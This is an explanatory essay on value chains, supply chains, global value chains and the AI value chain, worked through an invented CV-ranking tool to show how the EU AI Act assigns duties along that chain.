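# Value chains, supply chains, global value chains and the AI value chain in technology regulation

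## Four terms and one AI system to test them on

Value chain, supply chain, global value chain and AI value chain all refer to the firms and activities behind a product. Managers, economists, lawyers and officials all use these terms, but each term comes from a different field and was developed to answer a different question.

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School introduced the value chain in his 1985 book *Competitive Advantage*. *Global Value Chain Analysis* (Jones, Demirkaya and Bethmann, 2019), a US International Trade Commission staff paper, describes Porter's chain as the set of activities that one firm performs to bring a valuable product to market, from receiving materials to after-sales service. Porter wanted to find out which of those activities earn a firm its margin, the difference between what buyers pay and what the activities cost.

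A supply chain joins several organisations, from the first supplier of inputs to the final customer. Its managers want to know how the inputs reach that customer and whether anything will delay them. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Supply Chain*, a page of definitions from the University of Cambridge, therefore emphasises continuity, reliability and efficiency.

In a global value chain, each stage adds some value to the product, and the stages are spread across at least two countries. A product might be designed in one country and assembled in another, for example. Economists who study trade and development use the idea to work out which countries and firms capture that value.

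The AI value chain consists of the actors and activities that develop, supply, adapt and use an AI system. Regulators need to know who does what before they can assign duties. *The Artificial Intelligence Value Chain* (Casanovas, 2025) describes it as an economic concept that has become a legal one through continued use in policy documents and legal texts. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on the term, but Article 3, as originally adopted in 2024, does not include "value chain" among its 68 numbered definitions.

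Some writers also use "value supply chain", a rare term for a supply chain viewed in terms of the value that its sourcing and delivery create, but the term has no settled meaning. The nearest established phrase is "best value supply chains". AtlanticOER's *Key Terms, References, and Accessibility Descriptions*, part of an open textbook, defines these as supply chains that firms run for the total value to the customer, not for speed or cost alone.

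Policy documents often use these terms interchangeably. The software industry body BSA put "AI value chain" in the title of *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, then argued for responsibilities that fit a company's position in the "AI supply chain". In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) covers how to divide responsibility among those who build and use AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used "value chain" for much the same problem in *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*. Jones and colleagues write of global value chains "or" global supply chains as a single concept. The AI Act also uses both terms. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a distributor as someone "in the supply chain" and a systemic risk as one that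 can spread "across the value chain".

Swapping these terms often does no harm, although loose use of "value chain" can cause miscommunication among practitioners, according to *Development Value Chains Meet Business Supply Chains*. The choice of term starts to matter when someone has to decide which firms it covers, and this is easier to see by looking at a single product.

### The CV-ranking tool

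The following case is an invention, and so are all the companies in it.

A French software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A Dutch employer buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview. The tool uses an AI model that a US firm trained. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many different tasks. The French company accesses it through a cloud host, a company that runs other firms' software on its own machines for a fee.

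The model the US firm delivered could summarise a CV or draft a rejection letter, but it could not score applicants consistently. So the French company hired a contractor in Kenya, whose staff read sample CVs and labelled each one a strong or weak match for a job description. The French company then trained the model further on those labels. The cloud host runs the retrained model on chips that a US company designs and a manufacturer in Taiwan makes.

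| Party | What it contributes | Who receives it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese chipmaker | Manufactured chips | US chip designer |
| US chip designer | Chip designs, and the finished chips it sells | Cloud host |
| US model firm | The general-purpose model | Cloud host |
| Cloud host | Computing capacity and access to the model | French software company |
| Kenyan contractor | Labels on sample CVs | French software company |
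| French software company | The finished ranking tool | Dutch employer |
| Dutch employer | Job descriptions, incoming CVs and the hiring decision | Applicants |

Real AI products come together in much this way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, to map about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. The roles it describes include all seven in the table, from chip designers to the businesses that use AI applications. The map is densest around the large model developers because the search began from 36 of them. Public documents also leave out private deals, so the map could easily miss a labelling contract between a small software company and a contractor in Kenya.

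The tool compares each CV with the job description, gives the applicant a score, and shows recruiters a ranked list, which they may ignore. The European Commission includes almost the same product among its examples of high-risk AI systems, the category with the AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. It does so because the scores are a primary input to the decision, even though recruiters can overrule them. The Commission exempts software that only organises incoming CVs in a searchable database, and software that schedules interviews. The French company's tool ranks applicants, which brings it into the high-risk category, because that category covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

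### The vocabulary

Upstream means towards the source of the inputs, and downstream means towards the final user. Both words are relative, so the French company is downstream of the US model firm and upstream of the Dutch employer. Cen and colleagues draw the chain as a network of organisations linked by their relationships. They count one actor as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI-related activities.

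"Upstream" and "downstream" no longer fit when a network contains a loop. If the Dutch employer sends its hiring records back to the French company, which trains the next version of the tool on them, each company supplies the other and neither is simply upstream. Money can also move in loops. Cen and colleagues give the example of company A investing in B, which invests in C, which invests in A. "Chain" is therefore a simplification in all four terms.

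A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and a system is the usable product built around it. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In the invented case, the US firm supplies a model. The French company makes it into a system by adding the screen recruiters see, the rule that turns the model's output into a score, and the connection to the employer's files.

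The distinction has legal weight because the AI Act and similar frameworks assign different obligations to model providers and system providers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attempts to repair the definitions for that reason. Older definitions, written for earlier kinds of machine learning, are hard to apply to today's large language models. In the CV tool, the French company trained certain preferences into the model. The score below which a CV disappears from the recruiter's screen is set in the software around the model, and an applicant cannot tell the two apart.

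Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it performs differently on a particular task. The French company did this with the Kenyan labels. The NTIA notes that when downstream developers fine-tune a system, they may reduce the dangers they inherit from upstream or make them worse.

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. The French tool sends the text of a CV through the API and gets a reply, so the French company doesn't need its own copy of the model. Recital 97 also mentions software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of providing a model. Developers who build on a model may get it from a host, as the French company does, or directly from the firm that made it, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains. The route affects how much the French company can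 inspect for itself and who can change the model its product uses.

The AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The French company is therefore the provider of the CV tool, and the Dutch employer is its deployer. The US firm is also a provider, but of a model. The Act also calls the French company a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system.

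These labels describe roles, and a company that holds several has to meet the obligations of each, under *Recital 83* of the EU AI Act. If the Dutch employer had built the ranking tool itself, for its own recruiters and under its own name, it would have been both provider and deployer. A company can also change roles after the sale, for instance by putting its own trademark on someone else's high-risk system.

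Other companies in the table have no such label. The Act's collective term, "operator", covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. None of these categories is written for chipmakers or data-labelling contractors, although *Recital 88* recognises that many parties along the AI value chain supply the provider with tools, services, components and processes. Some researchers think regulators view the chain too narrowly. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) defines the chain by the resources that a network of actors puts into AI systems and gets out of them. Attard-Frost and Widder argue that regulators' frameworks leave out the whole life of the hardware, among much else.

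### When the ranking is wrong

Suppose the tool places well-qualified applicants near the bottom of the list because of gaps in their work history, and many of them have those gaps because of a disability. The recruiters read from the top and never reach them. The Commission names the low ranking or exclusion of candidates with disabilities or of a certain gender as a danger of such tools.

The cause could lie in several places. The text on which the US firm trained its model may have linked unbroken employment with merit. The French company may have told the Kenyan labellers to mark gaps as a weakness, or given them no instruction and left each to decide alone. It may also have tested the tool on too narrow a range of applicants. The cloud host may have moved to a newer version of the model without anyone rerunning the tests. The Dutch employer may have hidden every CV below a certain score,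 though the French company meant the score only for sorting. The chips are an unlikely cause, but a shortage of them could stop the tool from running, the kind of failure supply chain managers worry about.

Nobody in the table can see all of this. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that people who use AI services often have little view of what happens upstream, and the Dutch employer is in that position. The French company can see more but still depends on the US firm for information about how the model behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that reducing risk is rarely up to one actor and depends on whether knowledge reaches the right company in time. The paper also cites evidence that software providers have, in some settings, pushed risk management onto end-users, who may lack the practical control to do it.

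Policy writers disagree about what that means for responsibility. BSA wants each company's duties to match the information it has, and objects to duties over things outside its control. The NTIA saw good reasons to hold deployers accountable, because a system's effects depend heavily on the context in which it is used. It also reported that many commenters wanted accountability to cover a system's entire life. In this case, BSA's principle would make the French company's access to the model's inner workings a central fact, while the NTIA's reasoning about context would give more weight to the employer's hidden cut-off.

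The applicants have bought nothing from any of the seven companies, so a chain that ends at the customer stops at the Dutch employer and leaves out the people the tool rejected. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* counts the people an AI supply chain affects as stakeholders, along with those who contribute to it.

If the tool wrongly rejects applicants, who must answer for it, and does the answer depend on which chain the regulator has in mind?

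## The generic value chain: what one firm does and what it earns

In *Competitive Advantage*, Porter (1985) wanted to explain why one firm earns more than another in the same industry. He argued that looking at each firm as a whole would not reveal the reason, because a cost advantage can come from the distribution system, the assembly process or the sales force. So he broke the firm down into activities, each with its own technology and costs. He drew the chain for a single business unit, meaning one firm's work in one industry, because a chain for the whole industry would hide important differences between firms. People Express and United, for example, were both airlines, but they ran their boarding gates, crews and aircraft very differently.

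### Nine kinds of activity and a margin

Porter defined value as the amount buyers are willing to pay for what a firm provides. He measured it by total revenue, so the margin is revenue minus the cost of all the firm's activities. Five kinds of primary activity make, deliver and sell the product and service it after the sale. Four kinds of support activity provide the rest of the firm with purchased inputs, technology, staff and management.

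The table below applies the scheme to the French company that sells the CV-ranking tool. The figures are invented and based on revenue of 100.

| Activity | What it covers | In the CV company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound logistics | Receiving and storing inputs | Taking in employers' CVs and job descriptions | 10 |
| Operations | Turning inputs into the product | Running CVs through the model, scoring them, testing | 40 |
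| Outbound logistics | Getting the product to buyers | Delivering ranked lists to recruiters' screens | 5 |
| Marketing and sales | Giving buyers a means and a reason to buy | Demonstrations, pricing, contracts | 15 |
| Service | Keeping up the product's value after the sale | Installation, training for recruiters, repairs | 10 |
| Procurement (support) | The work of buying inputs | Negotiating with the cloud host and the labelling contractor | 1 |
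| Technology development (support) | Improving the product and the process | Training the model further on the Kenyan labels | 6 |
| Human resource management (support) | Hiring, training and paying staff | Recruiting engineers and sales staff | 2 |
| Firm infrastructure (support) | General management, finance, legal work, quality management | Accounts, legal advice, AI Act paperwork | 3 |
| **All activities** | | | **92** |
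| **Margin** | Revenue minus the cost of all activities | 100 − 92 | **8** |

Procurement costs only 1 because Porter uses the word to mean the work of buying. He counts the purchases themselves under whichever activity uses them, so the fee for running the model falls under operations and the Kenyan contractor's bill under technology development. Sorting activities into categories takes some judgement. Order processing, for example, could count as outbound logistics or as marketing, and Porter advises choosing the category that best reflects what the activity contributes to the firm's advantage.

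Margin is much narrower than value added, which is the price of a stage's output minus what the stage paid others for inputs. If the French company buys inputs worth 30, its value added is 70. Wages and other costs take 62, leaving a margin of 8. Porter rejected value added as a basis for cost analysis because the version then in use subtracted only raw materials, not the many other things firms buy, and drew attention away from the ways a firm and its suppliers can lower each other's costs.

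### When the model costs more

Suppose that 20 of the 40 spent on operations goes to the cloud host for use of the US firm's model. The US firm raises its price, the host passes on the whole increase, and the French company's bill rises by 25 per cent, to 25. Operations now cost 45, all activities together cost 97, and the margin falls from 8 to 3, a drop of more than 60 per cent. In general, if the bill rises by a fraction *r*, the margin is 8 − 20*r*, so a 40 per cent rise reduces it to zero.

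Porter breaks the cost of a purchased input into its price per unit, the amount an activity uses, and its effects on other activities. The French company could try to lower the price by threatening to switch suppliers, though it has only one AI model supplier. Porter took single sourcing, except in special circumstances, as a sign that the supplier had created switching costs, the costs a buyer faces in changing supplier. The company could also raise its price to employers from 100 to 105, which would restore its margin of 8 if none of them left.

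Or the firm could use less of the model by sending it only four-fifths of the text of each CV, which would cut the bill from 25 back to 20 and return the margin to 8. The missing fifth might contain an applicant's explanation of a gap in her work history. If employers notice that the rankings have got worse, they will complain and the cost of service will rise. Porter calls this kind of dependence between activities a linkage. In his example, a manufacturer buys high-quality, precut steel sheets, which simplifies production and reduces scrap. If employers notice nothing, the margin stays at 8, and the applicant bears a loss that the table doesn't show.

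### From one firm to the value system

Suppliers, distributors and buyers have their own value chains, and Porter calls the whole stream the value system. Each supplier's price includes its margin, so part of what the French company spends on operations is profit for the cloud host and the US model firm.

Firms in a value system can gain by cooperating. In Porter's example, a chocolate manufacturer supplies a confectioner with liquid chocolate in tank cars instead of solid bars. The manufacturer saves the cost of moulding and packaging, and the confectioner saves on handling and melting. How they split the savings depends on the supplier's bargaining power and is reflected in the supplier's margin. Porter therefore advises firms both to cooperate with suppliers and to bargain hard with them.

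The cloud host is a supplier to the French company, but for the US model firm it is a channel, a business that the firm's product passes through to reach the buyer.

Later writers stretched "value chain" to cover what Porter had called the value system. The Institute for Manufacturing's page *Value Chain* gives its own broad definition, which begins with an interconnected set of firms. The page also quotes a 2011 work by Gereffi and Fernandez-Stark, who study global industries, which says that the activities may sit inside one firm or be divided among several. Several of the definitions it collects include disposal of the product after use. The EU AI Act uses this wider sense when it mentions risks spreading "across the value chain".

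### AI work in Porter's scheme

The legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas tries out Porter's scheme on AI in an article on financial regulation. Casanovas (2026), in *La cadena de valor ética y jurídica de la inteligencia artificial*, lists eight primary activities:

1. acquiring and labelling data
2. designing the model's architecture
3. training and optimising the model
4. providing and managing computing infrastructure
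5. deploying the model and integrating it into a product or service
6. monitoring its performance and updating it
7. turning the model into a marketable product
8. supporting customers

The support activities are research on algorithms, data governance with ethical oversight, legal and regulatory compliance, and risk management.

Casanovas's list differs from Porter's version in two ways. It treats training as a primary activity, part of making the product, whereas the French company's table puts it under technology development, a support activity. Its eight activities also describe the chain of an AI system rather than a single firm. In the CV case, the US firm, the Kenyan contractor, the cloud host and the French company share the work, so a reader who wants to know any one company's margin would have to divide the activities among them.

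The scheme classifies ethics and law as support activities. Casanovas calls those activities crucial for reducing risk, but he objects to the classification because he thinks the scheme reduces social, regulatory and cultural matters to a single market dimension.

Suppose the law requires the French company to test its tool for bias against applicants with disabilities, and the test costs 2. The margin falls from 8 to 6, just as it would if the model bill rose by 10 per cent, so the legal duty counts like any other expense in the calculation. If a company that skips the test has a one in twenty chance of a fine of 30, the expected fine is 1.5. That is less than the cost of the test, so a manager who looked only at the margin would skip it.

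Porter does not treat support activities as minor, which partly answers the objection. He says that dealing with regulators can be among a telephone company's most important activities. He also lists government regulation among the things that drive a firm's costs, and estimates that permission to use double trailers could change an American trucking firm's costs by as much as 10 per cent. Casanovas quotes a later passage in which Porter argues that regulation can prompt firms to innovate, because they do not always make the best decisions on their own. In all these cases, though, law matters because it affects the firm's costs or sales. Casanovas wants to count benefits that earn no market return, such as those of public health care or education, and proposes a separate ethical and legal value chain for AI.

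### The Delta model

Arnoldo Hax of MIT and Dean Wilde thought that Porter's framework left out some of the most successful companies of the 1990s. Porter offered firms two ways to win, lower costs or a product buyers will pay more for. Hax and Wilde's 1999 article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, "The Delta Model", treats both as versions of a single strategy and adds two others.

**Best product** covers Porter's two options. The steelmaker Nucor competed on cost, making steel for $40 to $50 a ton less than modern integrated mills. The usual measure of success is the product's market share.

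**Total customer solutions** means selling a customer a wide, tailored bundle of products and services. Electronic Data Systems, for example, took over companies' entire computing operations and judged itself by how much it improved their finances. The measure of success is the share of each customer's spending that the firm wins.

**System lock-in** depends on complementors, firms whose products make another firm's product more useful. Most software ran on Microsoft's operating system, so customers bought it even though it was not the cheapest or, in the view of many, the best. Developers then wrote software for it because it had so many customers. Lock-in is measured by the share of complementors a firm attracts.

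The US Yellow Pages directories are an example of strong lock-in. When the market opened to competition in 1984, new directories offered advertisers discounts of 50 to 70 per cent. The incumbents still kept 85 per cent of the market, with unchanged margins, because advertisers wanted the directory that most people used, which was the one with the most advertisements.

The model is based on research into more than 100 companies, but much of the article's evidence consists of success stories that it ranks by stock-market value. One of them, the telecoms group MCI WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 after an accounting fraud. The lock-in examples have held up better because they explain why customers stay even when a rival offers a better or cheaper product.

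Casanovas regards the Delta model as an inside account of the platform economy. The model gives technology a central strategic role, puts keeping customers ahead of beating rivals, and attributes a firm's advantage to lasting ties among producers, suppliers, distributors and consumers. A platform firm profits by controlling the standards others build on, and the more of them build on it, the harder it is for anyone to leave. Porter's chain can record the resulting profit, but its nine categories don't cover developers who add to the platform's value without being suppliers, distributors or ordinary buyers.

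The US model firm may be in this position. Every company that builds a product on its model gives other customers another reason to use it. Switching would also be costly for the French company, which has trained the model on its own labels and tested the result. Suppose that repeating this work on a rival's model would have a one-time cost of 15, and that the rival charges what the US firm used to charge. The price rise costs the French company 5 a year, so switching would take three years to pay for itself. A manager who plans only two years ahead will stay and accept the lower margin.

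### Answerable to buyers

Porter's value system includes other companies only where they affect the firm's costs or the price it can charge. *Understanding Michael Porter*, in its chapter *Competitive Advantage*, illustrates this with McDonald's. Diners who get bad French fries do not care whether a potato farmer lacked proper storage, so McDonald's has to make sure that its growers meet its standards. This responsibility for suppliers can be demanding, but McDonald's takes it on because customers can eat somewhere else.

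The applicants whom the CV tool ranks have no such power. When the Dutch employer hides every CV below a certain score, its recruiters save time. In Porter's terms, the tool has lowered the buyer's costs, which may allow the French company to charge more. The hidden applicants affect what the company earns only if the employer hears about them and objects, or if a court or regulator imposes a cost.

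The Delta model includes more parties, but for the same purpose. MIT Sloan's *What is the Delta Model?* describes suppliers and complementors as companies to bring in so that the firm can deliver what it has promised the customer. Hax and Wilde's article treats law mainly as a danger to firms that succeed too well, noting that Microsoft, Intel, Visa and MasterCard were all facing the threat of suits from the US Department of Justice.

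A regulator might still want to see a company's value chain, since it would show which activity caused a fault and whether the company could have afforded to prevent it. But it would be hard to obtain. Porter observed in his introduction to the 1998 edition that most successful companies treat the details of their activities as proprietary, which is one reason rivals struggle to copy them. This secrecy also keeps a rejected applicant from learning whether the labelling, the testing or the shortened text pushed her CV down the list.

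## The supply chain: how inputs move between firms

Supply chain management grew out of a problem with surplus stock. In the late 1970s Keith Oliver, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, was advising the Dutch electronics company Philips. Its factories wanted large batches and long lead times (the wait between ordering goods and receiving them) because both kept production efficient. Its marketing department wanted variety and small batches so that customers could have what they asked for. Booz Allen's *Keith Oliver and the Birth of Supply Chain Management* describes departments working in silos, with conflicting goals that left the company with too much stock.

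Oliver's team first called its remedy "integrated inventory management". In *When Will Supply Chain Management Grow Up?*, a 2003 article written with Tim Laseter, Oliver recalls that the phrase was poorly received at a Philips meeting, where a manager asked what it meant. Oliver replied that the team was talking about managing "a chain of supply as though it were a single entity", and the manager suggested calling it that.

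The *Financial Times* printed the term "supply chain management" in a 1982 piece about Oliver. He and a colleague, Michael Webber, published an article on it that year. Credit for the idea is disputed. After readers objected to a profile of Oliver, the trade magazine Supply Chain Digital (2023) added that he had been part of a team, whose first project ran in Switzerland from 1980 to 1982 under Wolfgang Partsch.

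The supply chain concept at first covered a single company and its finished goods, so it was limited to one firm, like Porter's value chain. Managers later extended it to customers and then, from the late 1990s, paid more attention to suppliers.

### Who belongs to a supply chain

*Defining Supply Chain Management* (Mentzer, DeWitt and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the definitions in use and combined them into one. It defines a supply chain as three or more organisations or individuals directly involved in the upstream and downstream flows of products, services, finances or information from a source to a customer.

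Flows run in both directions, and several in the CV tool's supply chain run upstream. The Dutch employer pays the French company, which pays the cloud host. The French company also sends the Kenyan labels to the host, whose machines use them to retrain the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this exchange as a distinctive feature of AI supply chains. In a traditional chain the manufacturer usually handles all the design, whereas here the model provider supplies the model and computing power, and the downstream firm adds its own data and expertise. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data to make assistants for lawyers. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that organisations using AI also need a way to report problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them.

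Because the definition covers individuals and information, it arguably covers a job applicant who sends in a CV. But she enters the chain as the source of an input, and none of the usual supply chain measures cover what happens to her.

Mentzer and colleagues distinguish three sizes of supply chain. A direct supply chain contains a company, one supplier and one customer, such as the French company, its cloud host and the Dutch employer. An extended chain adds the supplier's suppliers and the customer's customers. An ultimate chain contains every organisation from the first source to the last customer, and can include a bank that finances one of the firms or a market researcher that advises another.

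They also distinguish the chain from its management. A supply chain exists whether or not anyone coordinates it, so the French company shares one with the Taiwanese chipmaker even if neither has heard of the other. Management begins when several linked companies coordinate their work to improve the long-term performance of each company and of the whole chain.

### Tiers, weak points and measures

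Companies count their suppliers in tiers. A tier-one supplier sells to the company directly, a tier-two supplier sells to a tier-one supplier, and so on upstream. Companies usually know who their tier-one suppliers are because they receive invoices from them, but for the tiers further up they depend on what their suppliers choose to tell them.

A single point of failure is a part of the chain whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Suppose the CV tool needs both the cloud host and the French company's own servers, each works 99 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent. Both work together about 98 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so the tool is down for about a week a year. A second host that takes over when the first fails would cut that to under four days. It would not help against a fault in the US firm's model if both hosts ran that model, because the model is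 in the tier above the hosts.

Managers usually judge a supply chain by its lead time, stock, cost and continuity (whether supplies keep arriving). These measures affect one another. Toyota once needed about four hours to reset the large presses that stamp its car parts, which made small batches impractical. According to Oliver, its engineers cut the time to 90 minutes and then to three minutes, which allowed the company to build closer to demand and hold less stock. In 2003 the computer maker Dell held less than three days' stock and collected payment from customers more than 30 days before it paid its suppliers.

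Holding little stock saves a firm money but leaves it less time to find a replacement when a supplier stops delivering. If a factory has three days of parts and its only supplier closes for ten days, the factory stands idle for seven days.

### The bullwhip effect

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, measured it for one retailer and one manufacturer.

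In their model, the retailer forecasts demand by averaging sales over the last *p* periods. It multiplies that average by the lead time *L* to set a target for its stock, then orders enough each period to return to the target. Suppose each period is a day, *p* = 10 and *L* = 2, so that an order placed at the end of Monday arrives at the start of Wednesday. If customers buy 100 nappies a day, the target is 200.

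A retailer normally sells 100 units a day and sets its stock target at twice its average daily sales over the last ten days. One day customers buy 120. The average rises to 102 and the target to 204, so the retailer orders 124, which is 120 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Ten days later the busy day drops out of the average. The target falls back to 200, and the retailer orders 96 although customers bought 100.

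Sales to customers differed from the usual 100 once, by 20. Orders to the manufacturer differed from their usual level twice, by 24 in one direction and 4 in the other. Variance, the standard measure of spread, averages the squares of these differences. The squares add up to 592 for the orders (576 + 16) and 400 for the sales, a ratio of 1.48.

The general result follows from the same steps. Each order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest demand, minus *L*/*p* times the demand that has just left the average. If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variances of the two parts add up:

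variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The ratio of 1.48 is a minimum because most retailers also keep safety stock, extra inventory held against surprises. A retailer that keeps re-estimating how much safety stock it needs makes its orders even more variable. Without safety stock, the ratio is exactly 1.48. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, rederived the formula as an equality by holding safety stock constant.

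The model also assumes that the retailer can return unwanted stock for free. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter, reports simulations in which this assumption has little effect on the results. The model keeps the lead time constant, which Michna calls unrealistic for many supply chains. It allows demand to be correlated from one day to the next, but this changes the ratio. If busy days tend to follow busy days, with a correlation of 0.9, the minimum ratio falls from 1.48 to about 1.31.

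A retailer can reduce the effect by averaging over a longer period. Doubling *p* to 20 lowers the minimum ratio to 1.22, while doubling the lead time instead raises it to 2.12. Sharing sales figures with the manufacturer also helps, by an amount that depends on the lead times. If the manufacturer sees only the retailer's orders and forecasts in the same way, with the same *L* and *p*, the two ratios multiply, and its own orders have at least 2.19 times the variance of customer demand. Sharing lowers that minimum only to 2.12. With lead times of ten days at both stages, however, it lowers the minimum from 25 to 13.

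In the CV tool's supply chain, the effect matters mainly for chips, because CV rankings aren't kept in stock. A cloud host that gains customers may order chips for them and for the further growth it now expects, and the chip designer may then do the same when it orders from Taiwan. Expected shortages make the effect worse. Chen and colleagues explain that buyers order more than they need when they think a supplier will ration its product by order size, which misleads the manufacturer about demand.

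### Software has suppliers too

A program's supply chain includes the libraries (ready-made pieces of code) it uses, the build tools that turn source code into a finished product, and the services that distribute the code and its updates. Many libraries depend on other libraries, so a developer who chooses ten may end up with several hundred, some of them maintained by volunteers.

In 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line library that adds spaces to text, from the main registry of JavaScript code. Software builds failed around the world, including at companies that did not know they used left-pad. In 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library that records what a program does, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Many companies struggled to tell whether they were exposed, because Log4j came inside other suppliers' products.

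A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. Under the NTIA's 2021 minimum standard, the list should include each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components, along with the list's author and date. A company with such a list can search it for a faulty version of Log4j instead of writing to every supplier. Some security laws now require these lists.

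An accurate list of a program's intended components would not have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, an American company that sells network-management software. Attackers got into its build system and added hidden code while the product was being assembled, so the code would not have been on the list. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates as genuine, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them before the discovery in December 2020. One way to catch such tampering is to build the program twice on separate systems and compare the results.

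A bill of materials for the CV tool could list the US firm's model, its version and the batch of Kenyan labels used to retrain it, but it could not show which of those labels led the model to mark down CVs with gaps in employment.

### "Value supply chain"

In a table comparing four kinds of chain, Casanovas defines "value supply chain" as the creation of value in the network that sources products and supplies them to a final customer. The rest of his entry describes an ordinary supply chain, which covers the physical flow of materials and products and is meant to improve logistics and stock control and lower costs. The article's English abstract uses the term "supply chain" instead.

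In *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, Casanovas and Noriega (2025) contrast supply chains, which follow the logic of goods, with value chains, which follow the logic of services and relationships. Applied strictly, that contrast would leave out the software supply chain, where the "goods" are files that anyone can copy.

Other writers do not appear to have adopted "value supply chain" in Casanovas's sense. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *What is a value chain?* quotes a 2008 report, co-published by the UN Environment Programme, that places its approach where supply chains and value chains overlap. Casanovas's term adds no firms, flows or measures to those already covered by "supply chain", so a regulator would lose nothing by using "supply chain" instead.

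### The CV tool, tier by tier

The table counts tiers from the Dutch employer, the tool's customer.

| Tier | Supplier | What it supplies | What could fail | What someone could tamper with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French company | The ranking tool | Its servers, or the company itself | Updates to the tool |
| 2 | Cloud host | Computing power and access to the model | The service, through an outage | The stored copy of the model |
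| 2 | Kenyan contractor | Labels on sample CVs | Delivery of new labels | The labels |
| 2 | Library maintainers | Pieces of code | Maintenance, or access to the code | The code |
| 3 | US model firm | The general-purpose model | Access to that version | Training data or the finished model |
| 3 | US chip designer | Chips | Supply, through a shortage | The design |
| 4 | Taiwanese chipmaker | Manufactured chips | Production | The chips during manufacture |

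A supplier's tier depends on the route its product takes. The US model firm is in tier three because the French company reaches the model through the host. If the French company bought access directly, the model firm would be in tier two. The chain continues beyond tier four. Valdivia (2024) follows AI's supply chain back to mining and argues that critical debates about AI have neglected it.

One company can occupy several tiers. Casanovas and Noriega note that the large cloud companies are now developing their own chips and models. If the French company's host did so, suppliers listed in separate rows would be the same firm, and a dispute with it could cut off all of those inputs at once.

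A regulator worried about outages or sabotage could use this map to decide where to require a backup supplier or a security check. The regulator would need other information to find out who profits. Mentzer and colleagues include flows of money in their definition of a supply chain, so the map could record that the French company pays the cloud host 20 to use the model. The host might pass on 18 of that to the US firm, or only 5, but these payments would not show either recipient's costs.

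The map also doesn't show who decided how to use the tool. Even if every supplier delivers on time, the bill of materials is accurate and nobody has altered the model, the Dutch employer can still hide every CV that scores below a threshold it chose, and the map would show this as a successful delivery.

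## The global value chain: stages spread across countries and who controls them

Sociologists and economists who study world trade developed the concept of the global value chain to explain which company sets the terms for the others and which countries keep most of the money, neither of which a supply chain map shows.

### From commodity chains to value chains

In 1977 the sociologists Terence Hopkins and Immanuel Wallerstein proposed tracing a finished article, such as a garment, back through its raw materials, transport and labour, as far as the food the workers ate. They called the result a commodity chain. They wanted to show that production had crossed borders for centuries, and later used ships and wheat flour before 1800 as test cases. In their account, rich countries kept the profitable stages and left the rest to poorer ones.

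The sociologist Gary Gereffi shifted attention from countries to firms. In 1994 he defined the governance of a chain as the "authority and power relationships" that determine where its money, materials and people go. *Global Value Chain Analysis: A Primer* (Gereffi and Fernandez-Stark, 2016) summarises the distinction he drew at that time between producer-driven and buyer-driven chains. In a producer-driven chain, a manufacturer whose technology or scale others cannot match runs the chain and owns much of it, as car makers traditionally did. In a buyer-driven chain, a retailer such as Walmart or a brand such as Nike dictates standards to its suppliers and makes little or nothing itself.

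Walmart and Nike are lead firms, companies whose decisions set the terms on which the other firms in a chain work. According to Humphrey's *Developing Country Firms in the World Economy*, lead firms set and enforce requirements for the product and how suppliers make it, partly because they fear that a supplier will otherwise fail to meet their needs.

Around 2000, researchers began to say "value chain" instead of "commodity chain", because "commodity" suggested bulk goods such as oil or grain. Many of them belonged to the Global Value Chains Initiative, a network that helped develop the theory's concepts, according to Sturgeon (2008). In *Global value chains in a post-Washington Consensus world*, Gereffi (2014) writes that the chains spread in the 1990s and 2000s from finished goods to components, and then to services such as call centres, medical procedures and research.

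Two definitions are now in wide use. Gereffi and Fernandez-Stark define a value chain as everything that firms and workers do to bring a product "from its conception to end use and beyond". The chain is global when networks of firms carry out those activities on a global scale. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2020* uses a definition that is easier to apply. Antràs, one of the report's directors, sets it out in a background paper, *Conceptual Aspects of Global Value Chains* (2020). A value chain is global if at least two stages take place in different countries, and a firm participates if it carries out at least one stage.

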